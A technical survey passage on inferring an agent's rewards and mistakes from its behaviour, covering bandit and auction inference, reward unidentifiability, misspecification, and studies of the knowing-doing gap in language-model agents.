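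One of the algorithms they study is *successive elimination*. The player tries all the remaining arms in turn, and drops an arm when its average payout falls behind the best by 2C, where

C = √(2 ln T / n)

T is the total number of plays and n is the number of times the player has tried each remaining arm. When the player drops an arm, the gap between its average payout and the best arm's must therefore be close to 2C, which the observer can calculate. Suppose payouts lie between 0 and 1 and there are 10,000 plays. The gap is about 0.38 if the player drops the arm after 500 tries, and about 0.19 if the player drops it after 2,000.

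Guo and colleagues prove that no method can estimate an arm's payout with an error that shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is now the number of times the player tries that arm. The error of their estimates comes close to this limit. A player that tries worse arms more often therefore earns less but makes the observer's estimates more accurate. In simulations with two arms, the squared error was roughly inversely proportional to the player's *regret*, the reward it lost by not playing the best arm from the start.

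This works only if the timing of the player's choices depends on the payouts. An *explore-then-commit* player tries arms at random for a fixed period, then sticks with whichever did best. An observer who mistook it for an eliminating player would estimate a gap of about 0.38 whenever the player gave up an arm after 500 tries, however large the real gap was. If the observer knows the type of algorithm, not knowing the constant in C is less serious, because the observer can still tell, for example, that one arm is twice as far behind as another.

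In 2019, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied the *assistive multi-armed bandit*, in which a robot helps a person who is still learning which arms she likes. According to Giles and Chan, this setup assumes that she is learning about the rewards but not about how her actions affect the environment.

Such a helper could learn from her choices. For example, suppose arm A pays out 80% of the time and arm B 50%, and she stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss. On her own, she wins about 71% of the time. But a helper who knows her strategy can tell from each choice whether the last play paid out. Once it has watched long enough to see that she leaves A less often than B, it can play A for her every time and win 80% of the time. If she instead explored for a fixed period before committing to an arm, the helper would learn nothing about the payouts until that period ended.

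### Bidders with little regret

Inference is harder when several players are learning at once, because each player's best action keeps changing. Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that the players have reached an equilibrium. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) instead assumes that each player learns well enough to have little regret. A player's regret in a repeated game is how much better, on average, the player would have done by always repeating the single action that was best in hindsight.

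They apply this to advertisers bidding for space beside search results. Suppose an advertiser's bids vary over a month. Each day, a fixed higher bid would have brought her 5 more clicks and cost £10 more, and a fixed lower bid would have lost her 5 clicks and saved £5. If she has no regret, a click must be worth between £1 and £2 to her. If it were worth less than £1, she would have done better with the lower bid, and if it were worth more than £2, with the higher one.

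In general, if a click is worth v and the advertiser's regret is at most ε, then for every fixed bid b′

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

where ΔP and ΔC are the extra clicks and extra cost that b′ would have brought. Allowing a regret of £2 a day widens the range to between £0.60 and £2.40.

The observer usually does not know how much regret to allow. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes treating both value and regret as unknowns and choosing, from the pairs that fit the agent's behaviour, the one with the least regret. For example, if the higher bid would have cost only £4 more, no value fits a regret of zero, because a click would have to be worth at least £1 and at most £0.80. The smallest regret that fits is £0.50 a day, which gives a value of £0.90.

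Nekipelov and colleagues used a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts whose bids changed often. They measured regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. For about 30% of the ads in an account, the smallest possible regret was at or near zero, and for the rest it was spread fairly evenly up to 40%. The researchers suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on many of the ads with higher regret.

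Nobody knew what a click was worth to these advertisers, so the estimates could not be checked. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the method on 120 people to whom they had assigned values. Groups of five bid in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes, and the participants kept changing their bids to the end. In the type of auction that search engines commonly use, the regret method had an error of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from the method with 30.6% error was statistically significant. In another type of auction, where bidding one's true value is always best, the regret method did no better than averaging each person's bids.

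The method worked worst for people with low assigned values. They bid too much, perhaps because repeated losses frustrated them, so the method overestimated what a click was worth to them. In the second half of the session, the participants with the lowest value lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the highest lost less than 6%. High regret may therefore mean that someone has a low value and overbids, rather than that they are still learning.

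### Detecting learning that is still under way

A fall in regret is better evidence of learning than the level of regret. Nisan and Noti calculated regret for each minute and found that it fell between the first and last thirds of the session for participants at every value. Calculating regret this way requires knowing the participants' values, which an observer usually doesn't.

Without them, the observer can test whether the choices changed. The woman choosing between cafés went to B six times, five of them in the first 10 days. If her policy had been fixed and her choices independent, the chance that at least five of the six visits would fall in the first 10 days would have been about 0.9%. This figure is valid only if the observer chose the 10-day cut-off before looking at the data.

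Behaviour can change for reasons other than learning. Café B may have hired a worse cook, or the woman may have known from the start that she preferred A and visited B for variety until she tired of it. In the second case, her executed policy changed while her learned policy stayed the same. The observer can check whether her early choices depended on her experiences, such as whether she was more likely to switch cafés after a bad lunch. An early probe, such as asking her to choose one café for an important occasion, could also reveal a preference that her ordinary choices did not show.

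The data can be almost useless if the observer is wrong about whether the agent is still learning. Giles and Chan simulated agents on a grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 runs by a Q-learning agent, an observer who assumed a fixed policy gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. The same happened when the observer assumed that an experienced agent was still learning.

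Assuming a slightly wrong learning rule did less harm. Giles and Chan varied, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the learner relied on the total reward of each run rather than on its existing estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. But these rules all belong to one family, and the observer knew the softmax temperature that all the simulated learners used to make choices. A person who learns from instructions, or by suddenly seeing how a task works, could differ much more from the observer's model.

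## Checking what the behaviour cannot settle

Every inference so far has relied on a *behavioural model*, the full set of assumptions linking an agent's reward to its behaviour, including what the agent has learned, what it believes and how it executes its choices. When the model was wrong, the inferred reward was often wrong too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that collecting more behaviour and inferring the reward and the behavioural model together cannot solve this problem without further assumptions.

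### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a behavioural model as a *planner* p, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any π, the planner that always returns π forms a compatible pair with every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose an agent faces two doors and always takes the left one. At least three explanations fit:

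| Explanation | Reward for left, right | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| It wants left and executes well | 1, 0 | Takes the better door |
| It wants right and executes perversely | −1, 0 | Takes the worse door |
| It wants nothing | 0, 0 | Takes the left door whatever the rewards |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate and show how to build all three for any policy. The first gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state, with a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. The second gives −1 for whatever the agent does, with a planner that picks the action with the smallest. The third combines a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, with a planner that has the whole policy built in.

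If an agent is known to be optimal, changing its environment can resolve some of the ambiguity about what it is optimising. This does not work if we assume nothing about how the agent plans, because it could then plan differently in every new environment.

The ambiguity matters if someone wants to act on the agent's behalf. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of a policy π, its shortfall from the best policy for reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted reward signals:

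max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies. If each door is worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper who always opens the left door for the agent risks losing the full 2. A helper who tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and by the theorem no helper can guarantee a smaller average loss.

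### Why simplicity does not single out the right pair

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no compatible planner-reward pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A degenerate pair adds only a few lines to that description, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so degenerate pairs are always among the simplest.

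Reversing both parts of a pair also adds little complexity, just a couple of minus signs. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as its opposite. A chess grandmaster may want to win and plan well, with a few human biases, or may want to lose but plan, with the same biases, as if the goal were to win.

The argument is only semi-formal in two places. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the one-character name "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little space, but there is no agreed definition of one. Second, a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, 20 extra bits make it about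 a million times less probable. So a pair and its reversal can be similar in length but differ greatly in probability, and the choice of language decides which is favoured.

The other informal step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so the account must contain information that is not in the policy.

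That is plausible for people but less so for simple programs. The shortest description of a chess engine's policy is probably the engine itself, including its goal and search procedure. The sensible pair may therefore be about as short as the degenerate ones, but simplicity would still give no reason to prefer it.

### Good knowledge badly used, or poor knowledge well used

The same problem affects claims about learning. Suppose the right door gives 0.6 more reward than the left on average, and an agent takes it 65% of the time. Under softmax choice, the agent may have learned the true difference but choose with a lot of noise, at a temperature of 1. Or it may have learned a difference of only 0.06 and choose with less noise, at a temperature of 0.1. Its choices depend only on the ratio of the learned difference to the temperature, so they are the same in both cases and cannot be used to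 tell how accurately it learned.

Probe tests help only if the observer assumes that they changed how the agent performed and not what it knew. Some conclusions require fewer assumptions. For example, mice that lick after one tone and hold back after another must be able to tell the tones apart, whatever they want. But concluding that they performed *well* requires assuming that thirsty mice want water.

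An agent may also know something the observer does not. If it can hear a dog behind the right door, going left is sensible, but in a record without sound that choice will look like a bias. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that records in fields such as healthcare may omit information the decision-maker had, making near-optimal decisions look poor and the inferred reward misleading. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, the observer should hesitate before calling the decisions mistakes.

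As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, economists often assume in their models that the agent sees circumstances the observer doesn't, which can make a deterministic optimal policy look random.

### How wrong a model can safely be

Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows for any planner, however strange. An observer whose model of the planner is roughly right might still hope to infer a roughly right reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out when this hope is justified.

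The observer assumes a behavioural model f, and the true model is g. An agent with reward function R* follows the policy g(R*), and the observer finds some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is *ε-robust* to g if R′ is always within a distance ε of R*. The full definition also requires that the same bound holds when f is the true model, that f can produce every policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

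The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

A wrong temperature is harmless by this standard. An observer who assumes twice the true temperature infers rewards that are twice their true size, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Mistaking random exploration for softmax choice does limited harm. In the earlier example, it hid the preference for B over C, but the observer still identified A as the best option. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax model is ε-robust only to agents that behave like softmax choosers with a slightly different reward.

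An error in the observer's discount factor can be much worse. However small the error, no ε below 0.5 is guaranteed. This holds for the optimal, softmax and maximum-causal-entropy models in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

Suppose an agent can go straight to a goal for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour worth nothing. The agent has a discount factor of 0.90 and goes straight. An observer who assumes 0.91 could explain this with a reward of 182 for the first step of the detour and −200 for the second, because 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0. But with the agent's real discount factor, those rewards make the detour worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2, which is more than the reward for going straight. A helper who planned with them would therefore send the agent on the detour.

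Mistakes about how the environment works cause similar problems. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, the ground is slippery, and an agent that steps right lands to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Its reward might be 1 for each landing, or 5 for up-right and −1 for the other two. Both average 1, so the agent behaves the same way under either. But on firm ground, where it always lands directly to the right, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. An observer who thought the ground was firm all along would expect the agent to keep stepping right there, and could be wrong.

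Slight errors in measuring the policy can matter too. At a temperature of 1, an agent that values left 0.01 above right goes left 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference goes left 49.75% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take more than 100,000 choices, even though their reward functions are as far apart as possible. Mistaking one for the other often matters little, because an agent that is almost indifferent loses almost nothing from the wrong choice. It matters more if the agent has strong preferences and a very high temperature.

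These results are worst-case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The explanation of the detour needed rewards of around 200 to account for a choice worth 1. If the observer can assume that no reward is larger than 1, the wrong discount factor changes the detour's value by at most 0.01, so it affects only close decisions. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the limits don't exclude the true reward.

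### Learning the bias from data

Because choosing a behavioural model is risky, an observer could try to learn one instead. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function as input and producing the demonstrator's policy.

They had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the reversed pair, so they tried two additional assumptions. The first was that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks and can learn the planner from those. The second was that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the network starts as an optimal planner and then adjusts to the data.

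Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators in small mazes. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Each also had a version with softmax errors. They then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much of the available true reward the plan earned. The average was 89.5% when some rewards were known and 86.4% with the near-optimal start. It was 79.7% when demonstrators were assumed to make softmax choices and 67.0% when they were assumed to be optimal.

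The network lost some of this advantage because it planned imprecisely. With optimal demonstrators, an exact planning model earned 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the network trained on known rewards. But the exact model earned only 8.7% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made softmax errors.

The most revealing results come from removing the extra assumptions. These are the figures for optimal demonstrators, including how often each method predicted their moves after the researchers had rearranged the walls:

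| How the network learned to plan | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| From a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| From the data alone | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network that learned from the data alone predicted behaviour best, but the reward it inferred was almost useless. Its planner and reward predicted behaviour well in combination, but neither meant much on its own. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to show that an observer has found the right reward.

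Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a behavioural model learned from data may be more accurate but will never realistically be perfect, so we still have to ask how much error is tolerable.

### When a known bias helps

Biases can also make an agent's goals easier to infer. Suppose left is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than right. A perfect maximiser always goes left, so an observer can't tell which of the three values is correct. A softmax chooser with a temperature of 1 goes left 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that this advantage can be as large as information theory allows, with an observer learning everything about the softmax chooser's goals and nothing about the rational agent's.

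The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed 0.70, because those who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake.

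The observer gets this benefit only with a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues wrongly assumed softmax choice, the inference could leave the true reward with a lower probability than it had at the start. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further off. An observer who assumes softmax choice will conclude that the nearby reward must be nearly as large as the distant one.

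The observer's model of the agent's bias does not have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. Even an observer who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, partly because they describe typical simulated cases instead of the worst possible ones. But these observers had to choose among a limited set of rewards, and someone had told them what kind of mistake to look for.

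### Stating what agents could want

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Two examples are "the demonstrator is close to optimal" and "this player wants to win".

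Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so whoever has the better hand takes the money. Her call is consistent with two opposite rewards. She may want to win, and think from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confidence that he holds the winning pair.

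If Alice were a computer program, an observer might settle the matter by reading the code. One version would estimate the odds from the cards and call if they were good, while the other would estimate them from Bob's manner and call if they were bad. But this assumes the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. For a human Alice, the observer would first have to identify the corresponding parts of her brain.

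Watching her play when she already knows Bob's cards would be more practical. If she called with a hand she knew would lose, that would suggest she wanted Bob to win, assuming she does not systematically act against her own goals.

### A checking routine

An observer cannot avoid such assumptions but can find out which conclusions depend on them. Suppose the left door from the earlier example leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, and the agent still always goes left.

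The observer should begin by refitting the data under rival models. Four explanations fit perfectly: the agent wants the red room, which is on the left; it goes left out of habit; it wants the blue room and wrongly believes that room is on the left; or it wants the blue room but chooses whatever it wants least.

The next step is a recovery test, in which the observer simulates agents of each kind, runs the inference on their behaviour, and checks whether it recovers the goals they were given. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function. Here all four simulated agents always go left, so the test fails, and no amount of data from the same set-up will separate them.

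Simulation can also show whether a new experiment would do better. Suppose the agent can look into both rooms before choosing, once with the rooms as they are and once after the observer has swapped them:

| Explanation | Red room on the left | Red room on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Wants red | Left | Right |
| Goes left out of habit | Left | Left |
| Wants blue, had a false belief | Right | Left |
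| Wants blue, chooses perversely | Left | Right |

If the agent slips on 10% of its choices, running each test once gives the pattern expected for its type 81% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 94%.

An observer with many possible environments has to choose which to try. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) try each in turn until they have a rough estimate of the reward. They then pick the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. It assumes a softmax-like demonstrator with a known temperature, and its guarantees weaken in proportion to how suboptimal the demonstrator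 is.

Before running the experiment, the observer should write down what each model predicts. A task whose reward the observer controls is also worth including, because the maze results show that a model can predict behaviour well even when the reward it infers is nearly worthless.

If the agent goes left and then, after the swap, right, the observer can report that the agent can tell the rooms apart and that its choice follows the red room rather than the left door. This holds under both remaining explanations. To report that the agent *wants* the red room, the observer must also assume that it does not choose perversely. Even then, the observer does not know how much the agent wants the red room, because the observer cannot infer its temperature from these choices.

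## Applying the tests to language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of a situation and names an action, which other software carries out. With such an agent, unlike with a mouse, researchers can set the goal in words, ask the agent what it knows, record its internal activity, and rerun a decision from exactly the same starting point. Several recent studies use this access to test whether an agent that chose badly lacked the relevant information or had it and failed to act on it.

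### Correct calculations, greedy choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tests Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, on bandit problems. The prompt describes a room of coloured buttons with unknown average rewards, and lists the model's previous presses and the reward from each. The model writes out its reasoning and names its next button, 50 times in all. Its parameters do not change during the game, so it can learn about the buttons only from the list.

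The researchers told the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to follow a standard algorithm called *upper confidence bound* (UCB). This gives each button a the score

mean payout + α √(ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of presses so far, N(a) is how many of them were on button a, and α is a constant. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term favours buttons with few presses and is infinite for a button that nobody has pressed, so the player tries every button before returning to any of them.

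Schmied and colleagues counted the model's reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in its calculations really had the highest score. They called its action *optimal* if it pressed that button, and *greedy* if it instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. These are the percentages of all decisions:

| | Greedy | Optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
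| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Schmied and colleagues give the greedy share as 58% in some places and 64% in others, both in their 2025 preprint and in the conference version. The figures differ because greedy choices after correct reasoning made up 58% of all decisions in the table, but 64% of the decisions with correct reasoning. They give the rate of correct reasoning as 87% in the text, although the top row of the table adds up to 90.3%.

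This mismatch between correct reasoning and poor choices is an example of the *knowing-doing gap*. But the scoring sets a low standard for knowing. Once the player has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, so a greedy choice counts as optimal. All the greedy errors must therefore have happened before the player had tried every button. On those turns, the model could get credit for correct reasoning by giving an untried button the highest score, without estimating any payout accurately.

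The gap may also lie within the reasoning. In the sample response that Schmied and colleagues publish, Gemma scores blue at about 1.17, green at about 1.47 and the untried buttons at infinity. It then contradicts this calculation by writing that green has the highest score, and presses green. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) finds that poker-playing agents' actions follow their stated conclusions more faithfully than those conclusions follow their reasoning.

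### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller versions, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, on reasoning that the models had written themselves. Training generally reduced regret. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried in ten-button games had risen by 12 percentage points. It also became less likely to copy the most frequent action in its history. When the researchers had repeated an action up to ten times, the rate of copying fell from 70% to 35%. A 1-point bonus for each new button during training raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

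The researchers conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, they trained only the smaller models, and they measured the gap only in the largest one because the smaller ones struggled to calculate the scores. The trained models made better choices, but the results don't show whether they were making better use of what they already knew.

Lower regret does not always mean more exploration. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on similar problems until they performed about as well as UCB. The gains often came from more sophisticated but greedier play, and the trained models were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and fail badly.

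A simpler change came closer to a probe test. Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start, which greatly improved their results, even without training. The models could therefore use payouts reasonably well once they had seen them, but they failed to collect this information on their own, even when the prompt told them to prefer untried buttons.

### Splitting a loss in two

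Gemma's written calculations cover only what it wrote down. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates an agent's beliefs from its internal activity. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. Over 200 runs it made 3,194 decisions, each after writing out its reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also made it choose in the same situations without reasoning.

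Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activations to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The probes assign a probability to each possible state of the game, and they treat these probabilities as the agent's belief. They then estimated how much the agent valued each state, using a one-step version of maximum-entropy IRL that compares actions only by the state each one leads to next.

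Let V(s, a) be the estimated value of the state that action a leads to from s. The agent's expected loss is the average difference between the best action in each possible state and the action it took. Okcu and colleagues split this loss into two parts:

R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

I = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

The averages are over the agent's estimated belief about s, and the maxima are over the possible actions a′. R is the *belief-action gap*, the value the agent lost by not taking the best action given its belief. I is the value of better information, how much more the agent could have gained by knowing the state for certain.

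Suppose the classifiers give a 90% chance that the agent holds the key. Heading for the door is worth 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't, while searching for the key is worth 0 if the agent has it and 1 if it doesn't. The agent searches, which has an expected value of 0.1. An agent that knew whether it had the key would get 1, so the loss is 0.9. Heading for the door would have had an expected value of 0.9, so 0.8 of the loss is the belief-action gap and the remaining 0.1 is the value of better information.

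These are the averages over all the decisions:

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap fell by more than 40% overall, and from 0.316 to 0.199 on the 762 decisions in states the classifiers had not seen in training. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs, even though the beliefs became less precise. After reasoning, the classifiers could place the agent within one square of its true position 60.8% of the time, down from 95.5%.

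### How much the fall in the gap can show

The loss of precision weakens this conclusion, because a vaguer belief can reduce the gap by itself. If the classifiers in the example gave only a 50% chance that the agent holds the key, both actions would have an expected value of 0.5. The gap would fall from 0.8 to 0 and the value of better information would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the agent had done the same thing. The table also shows a smaller gap and a larger value of information, so some of the change may come from the classifiers. The whole grid was in the prompt throughout, so the agent had no obvious reason to become less sure where it was.

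The estimated values are another weak point. In states held back from fitting, the value model predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. Without reasoning, the agent chose some moves much more often than others, so always guessing its most common move might have done at least as well as the model. If the estimated values do not describe what the agent is pursuing, the gap reflects the observer's error in estimating them rather than a mistake by the agent.

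Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate value models for the two conditions, so the two gaps may not be in the same units. They repeated the analysis with several softmax temperatures and the gap always fell, but changing the temperature does not put the two models on a common scale.

Despite the low accuracy, the network's internal activity contained enough information to work out good moves. In a related four-room grid, the same kind of value model predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves, but 96.0% of the moves of a planner that always takes a shortest route. In a separate analysis of the main task, the move the agent favoured at various points in its reasoning was on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with 45.2%, because more than one move can be on a shortest route, but it suggests that the goal in the prompt explains the agent's choices better than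 the fitted values do.

### Changing the reasoning to change the action

Okcu and colleagues' experiments on the agent's reasoning are stronger evidence, because they do not depend on the estimated values. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the agent choose at once. The average probability that it would choose the move it eventually made was 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, its most probable move stopped changing about halfway through.

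These changes in the agent's preferred move rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid. The researchers asked the agent about its surroundings at the same points, and an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of 682 cases where the preferred move changed. In three other cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

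The researchers tested whether the reasoning affects the choice by adding a sentence that said the agent's second-favourite move was correct. The agent switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its favourite in only 9.6% of cases.

Editing the network's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers could tell from this activity how close the agent was to a decision, but pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as pushing it in a random direction. An observer may therefore be able to read information from a network without having found the part that controls its choices.

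### Asking about the facts and the action separately

In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) used only questions and answers. They compared 17 fast systems, which score a list of possible actions without writing any reasoning, with GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Their 19,663 test situations came from sources including simulated households, text games, customer service, web browsing and programming. For each situation, they asked which action to take next, along with factual questions such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. The systems answered each question without seeing their answers to the others.

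In the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The table gives the results for three of these six and for Kev-9B, a weaker system:

| | All facts right | Wrong action when all facts right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong | Share of wrong actions with all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% | 10.5% | 29.9% | 85.2% |
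| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 17.2% | 32.2% | 80.9% |
| JEV | 83.3% | 20.8% | 38.1% | 73.1% |
| Kev-9B | 60.0% | 30.7% | 47.5% | 49.2% |

The last column is easy to misinterpret. The better systems make most of their errors after getting the facts right, partly because they seldom get them wrong. GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94.3% of situations, so if the facts didn't affect its choices, 94.3% of its wrong actions would also come from those situations. The actual figure is lower because a wrong fact made a wrong action almost three times as likely.

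Li and colleagues calculated the consequences of each action in the three simulators and found that many of the actions they had marked wrong were as good as the ones they had marked right. When GPT-6.1 answered correctly but then took an action marked wrong, that action was as good as the one marked right in 34%, 64% or 96% of cases, depending on the simulator. Its 85.2% therefore overestimates how often it chose badly despite knowing the facts.

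### Testing whether the facts determine the action

A system can answer every question correctly and still lack a fact that nobody asked about. Li and colleagues propose a way to check for this without consulting the system. Let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The observer groups together all the situations that share the same goal, rules and other context, and have the same correct answers to the factual questions. The questions are *sufficient* for a group S if

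⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅

where the intersection is over every s in S. In other words, at least one action must be correct in every situation that fits the answers.

Suppose a household robot has to find a mug, and the questions cover only which room the robot is in and what it is holding. In one situation the robot has already seen the mug on the shelf, and in another it has seen the mug in the sink. The answers are the same but the correct actions differ, so the questions are not sufficient. Situations with the same answers have to be compared all together, not just in pairs. If the correct actions in three such situations are {shelf, sink}, {sink, table} and {shelf, table}, each pair shares an action, but no action is correct in all three.

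Most real situations offer no guarantee of sufficiency, so Li and colleagues built 1,200 that do. Each has four rules in order of priority, such as a customer-service procedure, and the system must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or a default action if none does. A record of events establishes the four facts that the rules depend on, along with four irrelevant ones. JEV, a commercial system, answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, but its choice of action depended heavily on how it received them:

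| What JEV had to work with | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| The record of events | 79.1% |
| The record and the irrelevant facts | 75.1% |
| The record and JEV's own earlier answers | 96.8% |
| The record and the correct relevant facts | 97.4% |
| The facts without the record | 100% |

JEV made 251 errors when working from the record alone. In 125 of them it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied, and in 103 it acted on an irrelevant fact. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. JEV could find the facts and follow the rules separately, but often failed when it had to do both at once.

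The most effective repair was to have a short program make the final choice instead of the system. The program read the system's answers to the factual questions and returned the first rule on the list that applied. It was correct 99.6% of the time with JEV's answers, and between 96.5% and 100% for the four systems that Li and colleagues report.

Some systems did not need the repair. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99.1% of the time from the record alone. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8%, but most of its errors involved misread facts, and giving it its own answers raised its score only to 93.1%.

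### When the missing piece is a plan

The repair worked much less well in ordinary situations, where no short list of rules determines the action. Li and colleagues gave the systems the correct answers to the factual questions in 2,783 such situations. This raised accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points for all but two systems.

The researchers then gave JEV more relevant information on 644 household tasks, where it chose correctly 71.6% of the time without help. Providing facts such as where the needed objects were and which places it had searched raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Providing the next sub-goal, such as "fetch" or "place", raised it by 16.3 points. When JEV had to name the next sub-goal itself, it was right only 66.8% of the time. Many of its errors therefore seem to come from not working out what to do next, rather than from failing to act on a plan.

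Changing one fact at a time can also show whether a system uses that fact when choosing an action. In 83 customer-service cases, researchers edited a single field in a customer's record so that the policy required a different action. JEV and three other strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but changed their action in only 22–57% of cases. They gave the edit too little weight in their choice, like the rats that kept pressing the lever for devalued pellets.

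### How far a model uses its capabilities

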